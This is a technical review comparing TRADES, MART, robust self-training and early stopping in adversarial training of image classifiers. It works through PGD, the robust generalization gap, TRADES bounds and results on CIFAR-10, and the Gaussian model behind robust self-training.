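# TRADES, MART, robust self-training and early-stopped adversarial training: robust generalization gap and test robustness compared

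## Adversarial training and the gap between training and test robustness, 2017 to 2018

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input in order to change that answer. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. After adversarial training, a classifier withstands attacks on new images far better than an ordinary classifier does, and it withstands attacks on its training images better still. The difference between its accuracy under attack on training images and on new images is the robust generalization gap, which was about 50 percentage points in a 2018 measurement. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust generalization as a persistent challenge.

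Four methods from 2019 and 2020 can raise robustness on test images above that of plain adversarial training. TRADES changes the training loss to include separate terms for accuracy on clean images and stability under attack. Robust self-training (RST) adds unlabeled images to the training data, with labels guessed by an ordinary network. MART puts more weight on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure of. Early stopping keeps the network from the point in training where its robustness on held-out images was highest, without changing the loss or the data. A method can improve test robustness by narrowing the gap between training and test robustness or by fitting the training images better under attack. Telling which requires measuring robustness on both the training and test images.

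### Adversarial examples and the permitted change

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and showed that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction on a test image almost arbitrarily. The change had to be chosen for this purpose, since random noise of the same size did not have the same effect. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

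Measuring robustness requires specifying what the attacker may do. For small images, the usual rule limits the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. Most of this work uses the CIFAR-10 data set, where each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each number independently by up to a budget ε. The standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8, or 8/255 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is about 3% of the range. Some papers round this to 0.031, which is slightly smaller. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses 8/255 to compare 98 robust models on CIFAR-10.

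The rule is narrow and excludes, for example, rotating the picture by a few degrees, which would not confuse a human. But the set of changes it allows is easy to state and search, and it provides a common basis for comparing methods. The attacker usually also knows the network's weights, which makes this a "white-box" attack.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss on the training images small. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. The network returns a probability for every class, and the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one:

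$$\mathrm{CE}(p, y) = -\log p_y.$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this procedure. They replaced the loss on an image by its adversarial loss, the highest value that any permitted change can produce:

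$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, S the set of permitted changes, x′ an image that one of these changes makes of x, and L the ordinary loss. The objective is to find the weights for which the average adversarial loss is smallest:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x, y)\right].$$ The inner maximization looks for the change that hurts the current network most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images so changed. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify that image, whatever attack produced it. This is what set the approach apart from defenses against particular known attacks.

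The expectation in the formula is over the distribution 𝒟 that images are drawn from. Nobody can compute it, so in practice training uses the average over the training images, and the guarantee covers only those images. The robust generalization gap arises from this substitution.

Solving the inner problem exactly is also out of reach, because the loss is a complicated function of the image. An early shortcut was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for every color value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and moves each value by the full budget in the harmful direction. Mądry and colleagues took several smaller steps instead and corrected after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

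$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Under the maximum norm, the projection clips each value to its allowed range. For example, if a color value is 120 and the budget is 8, values from 112 to 128 are allowed. If the attack starts at a random point, 125, and the gradient stays positive, a step of size 2 leads to 127. The next step would lead to 129, so the projection returns the value to 128. The attack changes all 3,072 values at once and recomputes the gradient after each step. PGD-k is the attack with k steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2.

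The evidence that PGD solves the inner maximization problem well enough was experimental. For several test images, Madry et al. restarted PGD from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. For the outer problem, they trained on the attacked images as if these were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximizers. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss on the training images still fell steadily.

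Networks trained on one-step FGSM examples at the full budget learned to handle that narrow set of examples but had no robustness against PGD, a stronger attack. Training on PGD examples takes longer because every step of the attack needs its own gradient computation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, puts the computing time of adversarial training at typically more than ten times that of ordinary training. Below, plain adversarial training (AT) means training on PGD examples with the cross-entropy loss, as Mądry and colleagues set it out.

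Cross-entropy needs the correct label. TRADES and MART also use a quantity that does without it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities q lies from another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions on the clean and attacked images agree, and it grows as they differ. If a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the clean image and 0.5 and 0.5 on the attacked one, the divergence is about 0.19. This value is the same whichever class is correct, so a loss that uses the divergence to encourage consistency needs another term to encourage correct predictions.

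### Training robustness, test robustness and the gap

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robustness is the same share after an attack has altered each image. For a set of images S and an attack A,

$$R_A(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(A(x,y)) = y\},$$

where f is the network's chosen label and the indicator **1** equals one if that label is correct and zero otherwise. Training robustness is this share on the training images, and test robustness is the share on the test images. The robust generalization gap is the first minus the second, under the same attack. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) defines it so, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still does, with PGD-10 as its usual attack.

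Rearranging the definition gives

$$R_{\text{test}} = R_{\text{train}} - \text{gap},$$

and hence, for any two models under the same attack,

$$\Delta R_{\text{test}} = \Delta R_{\text{train}} - \Delta\,\text{gap}.$$

The invented example in the table below shows why the second line is useful. Suppose AT produces the first model, and two new methods produce models A and B.

| Model | Training robustness | Gap (points) | Test robustness |
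|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85% | 40 | 45% |
| Model A | 60% | 10 | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 40 | 50% |

Both new models gain 5 points of robustness on the test images. Model A loses 25 points of training robustness but narrows the gap by 30, while Model B gains 5 points of training robustness and leaves the gap unchanged. Test robustness alone would hide this difference, and the gap alone would make A look like a success and B a failure. The two models also need different improvements. Model A still fails on 40% of its own training images under attack, so a better fit might help it. Model B has little training robustness left to gain, and nearly all its remaining difficulty is in extending that robustness to new images.

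A small gap is therefore not a merit in itself. A classifier that always returns the same label is perfectly stable and has a gap of zero on CIFAR-10, but it is right only 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse to a single class when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. The identity holds whatever the reason for a change in either term, so it does not explain the change.

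All of these numbers depend on the attack used to measure them. Zhang and colleagues define robust error as the probability that some permitted change leads to a wrong label. An attack searches for such a change but may miss it, so measured robustness can overstate true robustness but never understate it. Training and test robustness may be overstated by different amounts, so the measured gap can be too large or too small. If a stronger attack lowers test robustness by 5 points and training robustness by 2, the measured gap grows by 3 points with no change to the network. Much of the later dispute over rankings concerns this measurement error, which is why AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020, became the standard test.

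### Data sets and networks

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, but divides them into 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class and makes classification much harder. SVHN consists of house-number digits from Google Street View. Singh and colleagues count 73,257 training and 26,032 test images; a larger version has more than 600,000 training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used the budget of 8/255 on all three datasets.

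The networks are residual networks, built from blocks that each add their output to their input. The small one, PreAct ResNet-18, has 18 layers. "PreAct" means that normalization and activation come before the convolution in each block. The larger ones are wide residual networks, which were introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). In WRN-28-10, the first number is the depth in layers, and the second is the factor by which the layers are wider than in the original design. The number of parameters grows with the square of that factor. WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, according to *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018).

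WRN-34-10 is the same design with more layers. The blocks come in three groups, and the depth is four more than six times the number of blocks per group (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). Four blocks per group make 28 layers and five make 34. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had five, so Zhang and colleagues call it WRN-34-10. The code that Mądry's group released describes it as a derivative of a "w32-10" model, and both names appear in papers.

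### The baseline of 2017

Mądry and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 results in June 2017. They later opened a public contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), to attack a network trained with their method, and released the network's weights in December. The table compares the paper's figures with the contest's leaderboard for white-box attacks.

| Attack | Mądry and colleagues | *cifar10 challenge* |
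|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% | – |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 55.55% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% | – |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% | 47.04% |
| PGD-20 with 10 random restarts | – | 45.21% |
| Strongest entry, August 2018 | – | 44.71% |

Later papers quote the 47.04% accuracy under PGD-20 as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, list it next to a clean accuracy of 87.30%. It is more than a percentage point above the 45.8% in the original paper, for nominally the same attack on the same kind of network. Some of the later differences between methods are no bigger than this gap.

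Adding steps to the attack lowers accuracy a lot at first and less later. In the paper, going from one step to seven lowered accuracy by 6 points, and going from seven to twenty lowered it by another 4. On the leaderboard, ten restarts and eight months of outside effort lowered it by a little over 2 more. This fits the conjecture that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses gradients, at least for this network. Access to the network's weights made a larger difference. When Mądry and colleagues computed the PGD-7 changes on a separately trained copy, the network classified 64.2% of the changed images correctly, against 50.0% when the changes were computed on the network itself.

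They called the result significant but "far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to improve it. Throughout the paper, larger networks reached lower adversarial loss in training. These numbers don't separate the accuracy lost to a poor fit to the training images from the accuracy lost to a failure to generalize.

### The gap as Schmidt and colleagues measured it

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD and tracked its accuracy under attack on both training and test images. The network fitted the training set fully, even under attack, but its accuracy under attack on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. The robust generalization gap therefore accounted for almost the whole shortfall in test robustness.

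Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so the network recognized objects in new pictures well enough, but its answers were much less stable under attack on those pictures than on the training images. Schmidt and colleagues found this surprising because well-tuned convolutional networks seldom overfit much on standard image data. The same experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave about 90% test accuracy under attack with only a small gap, so adversarial training does not always produce a large one. They traced the difference to the digits being almost purely black and white, which lets a network undo small changes by rounding each pixel. When they built a rounding layer into the network, it needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust, but the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

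Large networks commonly reach near-complete robustness on their training images, but not all networks do. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained WRN-28-10 with AT and with TRADES, without weight decay, data augmentation or other explicit regularization, and both reached almost 100% on the training images under PGD-10. On the much smaller PreAct ResNet-18, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports 84% training and 43% test robustness after 200 epochs, a gap of 41 points. The same paper reports that the gap in ordinary training always stays below 10 points. Network size is the most likely reason for the lower training figure, though the two studies also differ in other settings. Because the gap depends on the network and training run, figures from different papers are not directly comparable. The gap also depends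 on when in training it is measured, since Rice and colleagues later found that test robustness falls late in training while training robustness keeps rising, which they named robust overfitting.

Schmidt and colleagues proposed that the gap came from too little training data. They proved, for a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud, that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification, whatever the learning algorithm. They also trained networks on nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN they used 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in evaluation, and for each subset and attack strength they kept the best result over all training budgets and network sizes. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, the only one of the three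 datasets with enough images to show a plateau, clean accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

From this they concluded that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The suggestion was reasonable, since 47% was then the best published robustness on the data set and tuning the architecture had not improved on it. But it is weaker than the theorem, which covers every possible algorithm, though only for Gaussian clouds. The experiment used real images but only networks trained by AT, so it shows that AT improves with more data, but not how much more robustness a different loss could get from the same 50,000 images.

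## TRADES, January 2019: separating accuracy from stability

A network that fails on an attacked image may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly and change its prediction under attack. Plain adversarial training (AT) lowers the loss on attacked images without distinguishing these two failures. In January 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization), which has a separate loss term for each.

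### Natural error and boundary error

The theory behind TRADES concerns two classes, with the labels −1 and +1. The network returns a single score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where the score is zero. Natural error is the probability that the network misclassifies a clean image. Robust error, which also counts correct answers that an attack can change, exceeds it by the boundary error, the probability that the network classifies an image correctly although the decision boundary passes within the budget ε of it:

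$$\underbrace{\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)}_{\text{robust error}} = \underbrace{\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)}_{\text{boundary error}}.$$

This holds for every classifier, because leaving an image unchanged is also permitted, so every natural error is a robust error too.

Zhang and colleagues gave a toy example in which lowering one part of the robust error raises the other. The input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. The correct label alternates in stripes as wide as the budget: negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has a natural error of 0. But every point lies within 0.1 of a neighboring stripe, so an attacker can always change the answer, and the boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that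 always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the inputs, but no attack can change its answer. Its natural error is 1/2, its boundary error is 0, and its robust error is 1/2, the lowest possible here.

Real images do not seem to be arranged as in the toy example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including TRADES first author Hongyang Zhang, measured the distance between images of different classes in four data sets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They also proved that when classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors under changes of up to r. An accurate and robust classifier should therefore exist for these images, and they attributed the accuracy lost in practice to the robust training methods. The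 split into natural and boundary error does not depend on the toy example, though, and remains useful for interpreting results.

### The upper bound and the matching lower bound

No one can train a network by minimizing these errors directly, since an error count does not change smoothly with the weights. Training uses a surrogate loss φ instead, a smoother function of the score times the label. One example is the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), which is zero for confident correct answers and grows as the score moves to the wrong side. Zhang and colleagues required φ to be classification-calibrated. This means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. Their Theorem 3.1 is the bound

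$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} \phi\!\left(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\right).$$

The left side is the classifier's robust error minus the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach. The first term on the right applies ψ⁻¹ to the excess surrogate loss, which is the average loss on clean images minus its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ depends only on the choice of φ and converts this excess loss into an upper limit on the excess natural error; for the hinge loss, it is the identity. The second term compares each image's score with its score after the worst permitted change, and is large when the two have opposite signs. The bound holds for every data distribution, every measurable f and every positive λ, as long as φ is never negative and φ(0)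 is at least 1.

The proof splits the left side into excess natural error and boundary error. An older result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) shows that the excess natural error is at most the first term. To bound the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues count all images near the decision boundary, including those that the network misclassifies. For each of these images, some permitted change flips the sign of the score, so the product f(x′)f(x) is negative and φ is at least 1. The average of φ is therefore at least the share of such images. Including the misclassified images removes the label from the second term, but it also loosens the bound, because a misclassified image near the boundary counts in both terms.

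The matching lower bound, Theorem 3.2, rules out any bound of this form that is smaller in every case. It applies to losses that fall to zero for large arguments. For any excess error between 0 and 1, there is some distribution, classifier and λ for which the two sides are arbitrarily close. This is a worst-case result, and the proof uses an extreme example in which the data sit at two points and the classifier gives both the same label. The classifier therefore has no boundary error, and the second term almost vanishes, so this example does not show how tight that term is for a network whose boundary runs close to many images.

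To gauge how tight the bound is, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, with the hinge loss as φ, and computed both sides of the bound on test images. The sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. The robust error was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it was meant to limit.

The bound also compares robust error with the best natural error, which robust error may be unable to reach. In the striped example, the best natural error is 0 and the best robust error is 1/2, so the left side never falls below 1/2. Zhang and colleagues explained in a 2019 talk that they chose this comparison because a robust error within δ of the best natural error is also within δ of the lowest robust error that any sufficiently accurate classifier can have. They considered this guarantee an advantage over AT, which had none at the time. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds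 for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) has since proved bounds for the AT loss with two classes, relative to the best robust error. For convex losses, such as the hinge loss, these bounds depend on the data distribution, because minimizing the loss under attack does not minimize the robust error for some unusual distributions.

### The loss for many classes

With ten classes, the network returns ten probabilities rather than a single score whose sign could flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced φ with a multiclass loss, such as cross-entropy, and called this extension a heuristic. They also simplified the objective by dropping the function ψ⁻¹ and moving λ from inside the loss to the front of the second term, where it became a weight of 1/λ.

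Let p be the clean prediction and q the attacked one. Their cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the clean image, so the attacker cannot change it. The worst permitted change is therefore the same whether the attack raises the cross-entropy or the KL divergence. Later papers write the penalty with the KL divergence, among them *SORA* (2026):

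$$L_{\text{TRADES}}(\theta, x, y) = \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right).$$

A larger weight β, written as 1/λ in the original paper, puts more emphasis on stability. In the striped example, the solution approaches the accurate classifier as β goes to zero and the constant classifier as β grows without limit. On the page with their code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10.

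The AT loss compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with the correct label. The TRADES loss instead compares that prediction with the network's own prediction on the clean image, and it uses the label only in the clean cross-entropy term.

### The algorithm

For CIFAR-10, with color values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and compute the network's clean predictions.
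2. Add a small random shift to every image, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that increase the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. After each step, project the image back to within 0.031 of the original.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of the whole loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

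Without the random shift, the attack would never start. At the clean image the two predictions agree, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient gives it no direction to move in. AT does not have this problem because its attack raises the cross-entropy with the label, which usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image. The shift can be tiny, about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, because PGD ignores the size of the gradient. Once the gradient is nonzero, the first step has the full length of 0.007, and five steps in one direction are enough to reach the limit of the budget. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, offers this procedure, including the shift, as a separate attack.

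### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The network predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked one, so the attack has changed its answer from the first class to the second. With the clean prediction first, as in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), the divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 = 0.208$$

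from the unrounded terms. The clean cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. For AT, only the attacked prediction matters, and its cross-entropy is −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The table uses the same attacked image throughout, although in training each method would search for its own.

| Part of the loss | AT | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean | – | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| β × divergence | – | 0.208 | 1.251 |
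| Cross-entropy, attacked | 0.916 | – | – |
| Total | 0.916 | 0.565 | 1.608 |

At β = 6, the stability penalty makes up more than three quarters of the TRADES loss, but it is zero when the network makes the same wrong prediction on the clean and perturbed images. If both predictions were (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), both methods would have a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.609.

The two losses differ more clearly in their derivatives, which drive training, than in their totals. The derivatives here are taken with respect to the scores that the network converts into probabilities. For the attacked image, the derivative of the AT loss is the attacked prediction minus the label, or (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1). AT therefore raises the score of the correct class until the probability of that class reaches 1. The derivative of the TRADES loss is β times the difference between the attacked prediction and the clean one, or (−1.8,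 1.8, 0) at β = 6. This derivative is larger, but it falls to zero once the attacked prediction matches the clean one, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

TRADES also changes the clean prediction. For the clean score of the correct class, the cross-entropy contributes a derivative of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which raises the score. The penalty contributes β × 0.7 × (ln(0.7/0.4) − 0.208), or about 0.25β, which lowers it. At β = 1 the sum is still slightly negative, so the score rises. At β = 6 the sum is about +1.2, so the update lowers the network's confidence in the correct class on the clean image, which also brings the two predictions closer together. The calculation treats the clean and attacked scores as independent, although in a real network they share all their weights. It still shows how a high β can reduce clean accuracy.

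*THAT* (2021), which proposes another training method for large data sets, argues that when there are many classes, those with probabilities near zero dominate the sum in the divergence, although they hardly matter for the network's answer.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with different values of β and attacked them with PGD-20. The last column below is clean accuracy minus test robustness, which estimates the boundary error.

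| β | Clean accuracy | Test robustness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8 |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1 |

Between the first row and the last, natural error rose by 9.6 points and boundary error fell by 33.7, so robustness rose by 24.1 points. Most of this gain came with little loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2.

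On MNIST, the same range of β raised robustness from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggested that MNIST is probably the easier task. The distance between classes does not explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST images of different classes are also about seven times the perturbation budget apart.

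For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10, the same network design Mądry and colleagues used, and again attacked it with PGD-20. The table includes an older loss by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, which adds the cross-entropy on attacked images to the cross-entropy on clean ones. Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with this loss, using the same network, batch size, learning rate and attack steps as for TRADES.

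| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Test robustness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26 |
| Clean plus attacked cross-entropy | 85.25% | 45.89% | 39.36 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31 |

At β = 6, TRADES was 9.6 points more robust than the AT model and 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. The whole gain came from a drop of about 12 points in the boundary error, which the penalty targets. At β = 1, TRADES was better on both measures, but the boundary error hardly changed. Most of the 2-point gain in robustness came from higher clean accuracy.

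The older loss is the more informative comparison. Like TRADES, it has one term for clean images and one for attacked images, but it compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label, and it did no better than AT. So a separate term for clean images is not enough to explain the result at β = 6. The attack matters too, since robustness was 0.15% when Zhang and colleagues retrained a method that penalizes changes in the prediction under random noise rather than under an attack.

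The AT figure was not unfairly low for its time, since the AT model that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves reached 47.66%. A longer attack of 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES score only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Other kinds of attack found more errors, and by December 2020 the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues kept for this model listed 52.92%. The size of the advantage over AT also depended on stopping training at an early checkpoint and on settings such as weight decay and batch normalization. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines unstable runs.

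Zhang and colleagues also tested the models against attacks computed on other networks. When the attacks were computed on an ordinary network, the TRADES model at β = 1 classified 87.60% of the images correctly and their AT model 84.39%. This lead of 3.2 points is almost exactly their difference in clean accuracy, so it is little evidence that the TRADES model is more stable. Stronger support came from the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest on small images from 200 classes in which attackers saw only the model's predicted label. An entry based on TRADES won out of about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers had to change an image 11.41% more to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

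### What the theory leaves out

Every quantity in Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 is an average over the whole population of images. In training, TRADES, like AT, uses an average over the training images instead. Zhang and colleagues left the analysis of finite samples to future research, except for one result in their appendix that covers only linear classifiers. That result bounds robust error by the share of training examples that an attack can bring within a chosen margin of the boundary, plus a term that shrinks with more examples and a wider margin. The bound does not include the TRADES penalty. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect lower robust error if training succeeds on the population, but no reason to expect a smaller robust generalization gap than with AT.

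Robust error is the sum of natural and boundary error, so the gap is the sum of the loss of clean accuracy and the loss of stability between training and test images. Yang and colleagues report the figures needed to separate the two on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10. For TRADES at β = 6, the gap was 42.7 points, of which 14.5 came from clean accuracy and 28.2 from stability. For AT, it was 49.9 points, with 16.3 from clean accuracy and 33.6 from stability. Loss of stability made up about two thirds of the gap in both cases, even though TRADES trains for stability directly.

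The gap did not shrink steadily as the penalty grew, either. Adding the gap to test robustness gives training robustness, the last column here.

| β | Test robustness | Gap (points) | Training robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7% | 44.6 | 88.3% |
| 3 | 46.6% | 47.7 | 94.3% |
| 6 | 48.6% | 42.7 | 91.2% |

From β = 1 to 3, test robustness rose because the network fitted the training images better under attack, even though the gap widened. From β = 3 to 6, training robustness fell, and test robustness rose only because the gap narrowed by more than that. Yang and colleagues give one figure per setting without a margin of error, so the exact turning point may not be reliable. But the same penalty can evidently improve test robustness either by raising training robustness or by narrowing the gap.

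*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves guarantees for a multi-class loss that, like TRADES, penalizes the difference between a model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. In a matched comparison on CIFAR-10, the new loss beat TRADES by 0.6 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack, but the paper still names generalization as a key open issue for complex networks.

Zhang and colleagues did point to one way the stability penalty's training average could be brought closer to its population average, which is to add unlabeled images to the training data. The penalty can be computed on these images because it needs no label.

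## Robust self-training, May 2019: adding unlabeled images

Schmidt and colleagues had argued that robustness takes more data than CIFAR-10 provides, but labeling new images is expensive. In May 2019, two groups independently added unlabeled images to robust training. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced robust self-training (RST), and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) introduced unsupervised adversarial training. Both groups began with the Gaussian model that Schmidt and colleagues had used to work out how many examples robustness requires.

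### The Gaussian model

In this model, an input x is a list of d numbers, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Positive inputs scatter around a point μ and negative ones around −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner does not know μ but can estimate it by flipping the signs of the negative examples and averaging all the examples. The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ is this average.

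For any such linear classifier, Carmon and colleagues give the robust error in closed form:

$$\text{robust error} = Q(a - b), \qquad a = \frac{\mu\cdot\theta}{\sigma\,|\theta|}, \qquad b = \frac{\epsilon\,(|\theta_1| + \dots + |\theta_d|)}{\sigma\,|\theta|},$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and |θ| is the length of θ. The distance from the center of a class to the decision boundary is a, in units of the noise. In the same units, b is how far an attacker can push an input toward the boundary. The attacker moves every coordinate by ε, and these small moves add up, so the push grows with the number of coordinates. With b set to zero, the formula gives the clean error.

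To compare sample sizes, Carmon and colleagues set the squared length of μ to d and σ² to √(n₀d). With this choice, n₀ labeled examples are enough for the averaging rule to reach a clean error of at most 1/3. Reaching a robust error of at most 0.1% takes more examples by a multiple of the factor

$$F = \epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

Suppose that d/n₀ is 1,000,000 and ε is 0.25. Then F is 0.0625 × 1,000 = 62.5. The theorems give these sufficient numbers:

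| Goal | Labeled examples | Unlabeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error of at most 1/3 | n₀ | 0 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, labels only | 4F·n₀ = 250 n₀ | 0 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, self-training | n₀ | 288F·n₀ = 18,000 n₀ |

The theorems hold only when F exceeds a constant that the paper doesn't specify, but the closed form gives the errors at these values. With n₀ labeled examples, averaging puts the boundary about 1 standard deviation of the noise from the class centers, which gives a clean error of 16%. The attacker can push an input by about 6 standard deviations, so the robust error is close to 100%. With 250 n₀ examples, the distance to the boundary grows to about 14 standard deviations, while the attacker can never push an input by more than 7.9.

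A better learning rule might need fewer labels than averaging does. Schmidt and colleagues proved a limit for every rule, which in this notation is

$$n \le \frac{F\,n_0}{8\log d} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{expected robust error} \ge \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1d\right).$$

A classifier that ignores its input has a robust error of 1/2, so below this limit learning is practically useless. The proof treats the coordinates of μ as random. With few examples, the best estimate of μ has coordinates smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract this estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two classes then have the same distribution given the training examples, and no classifier can distinguish them better than chance.

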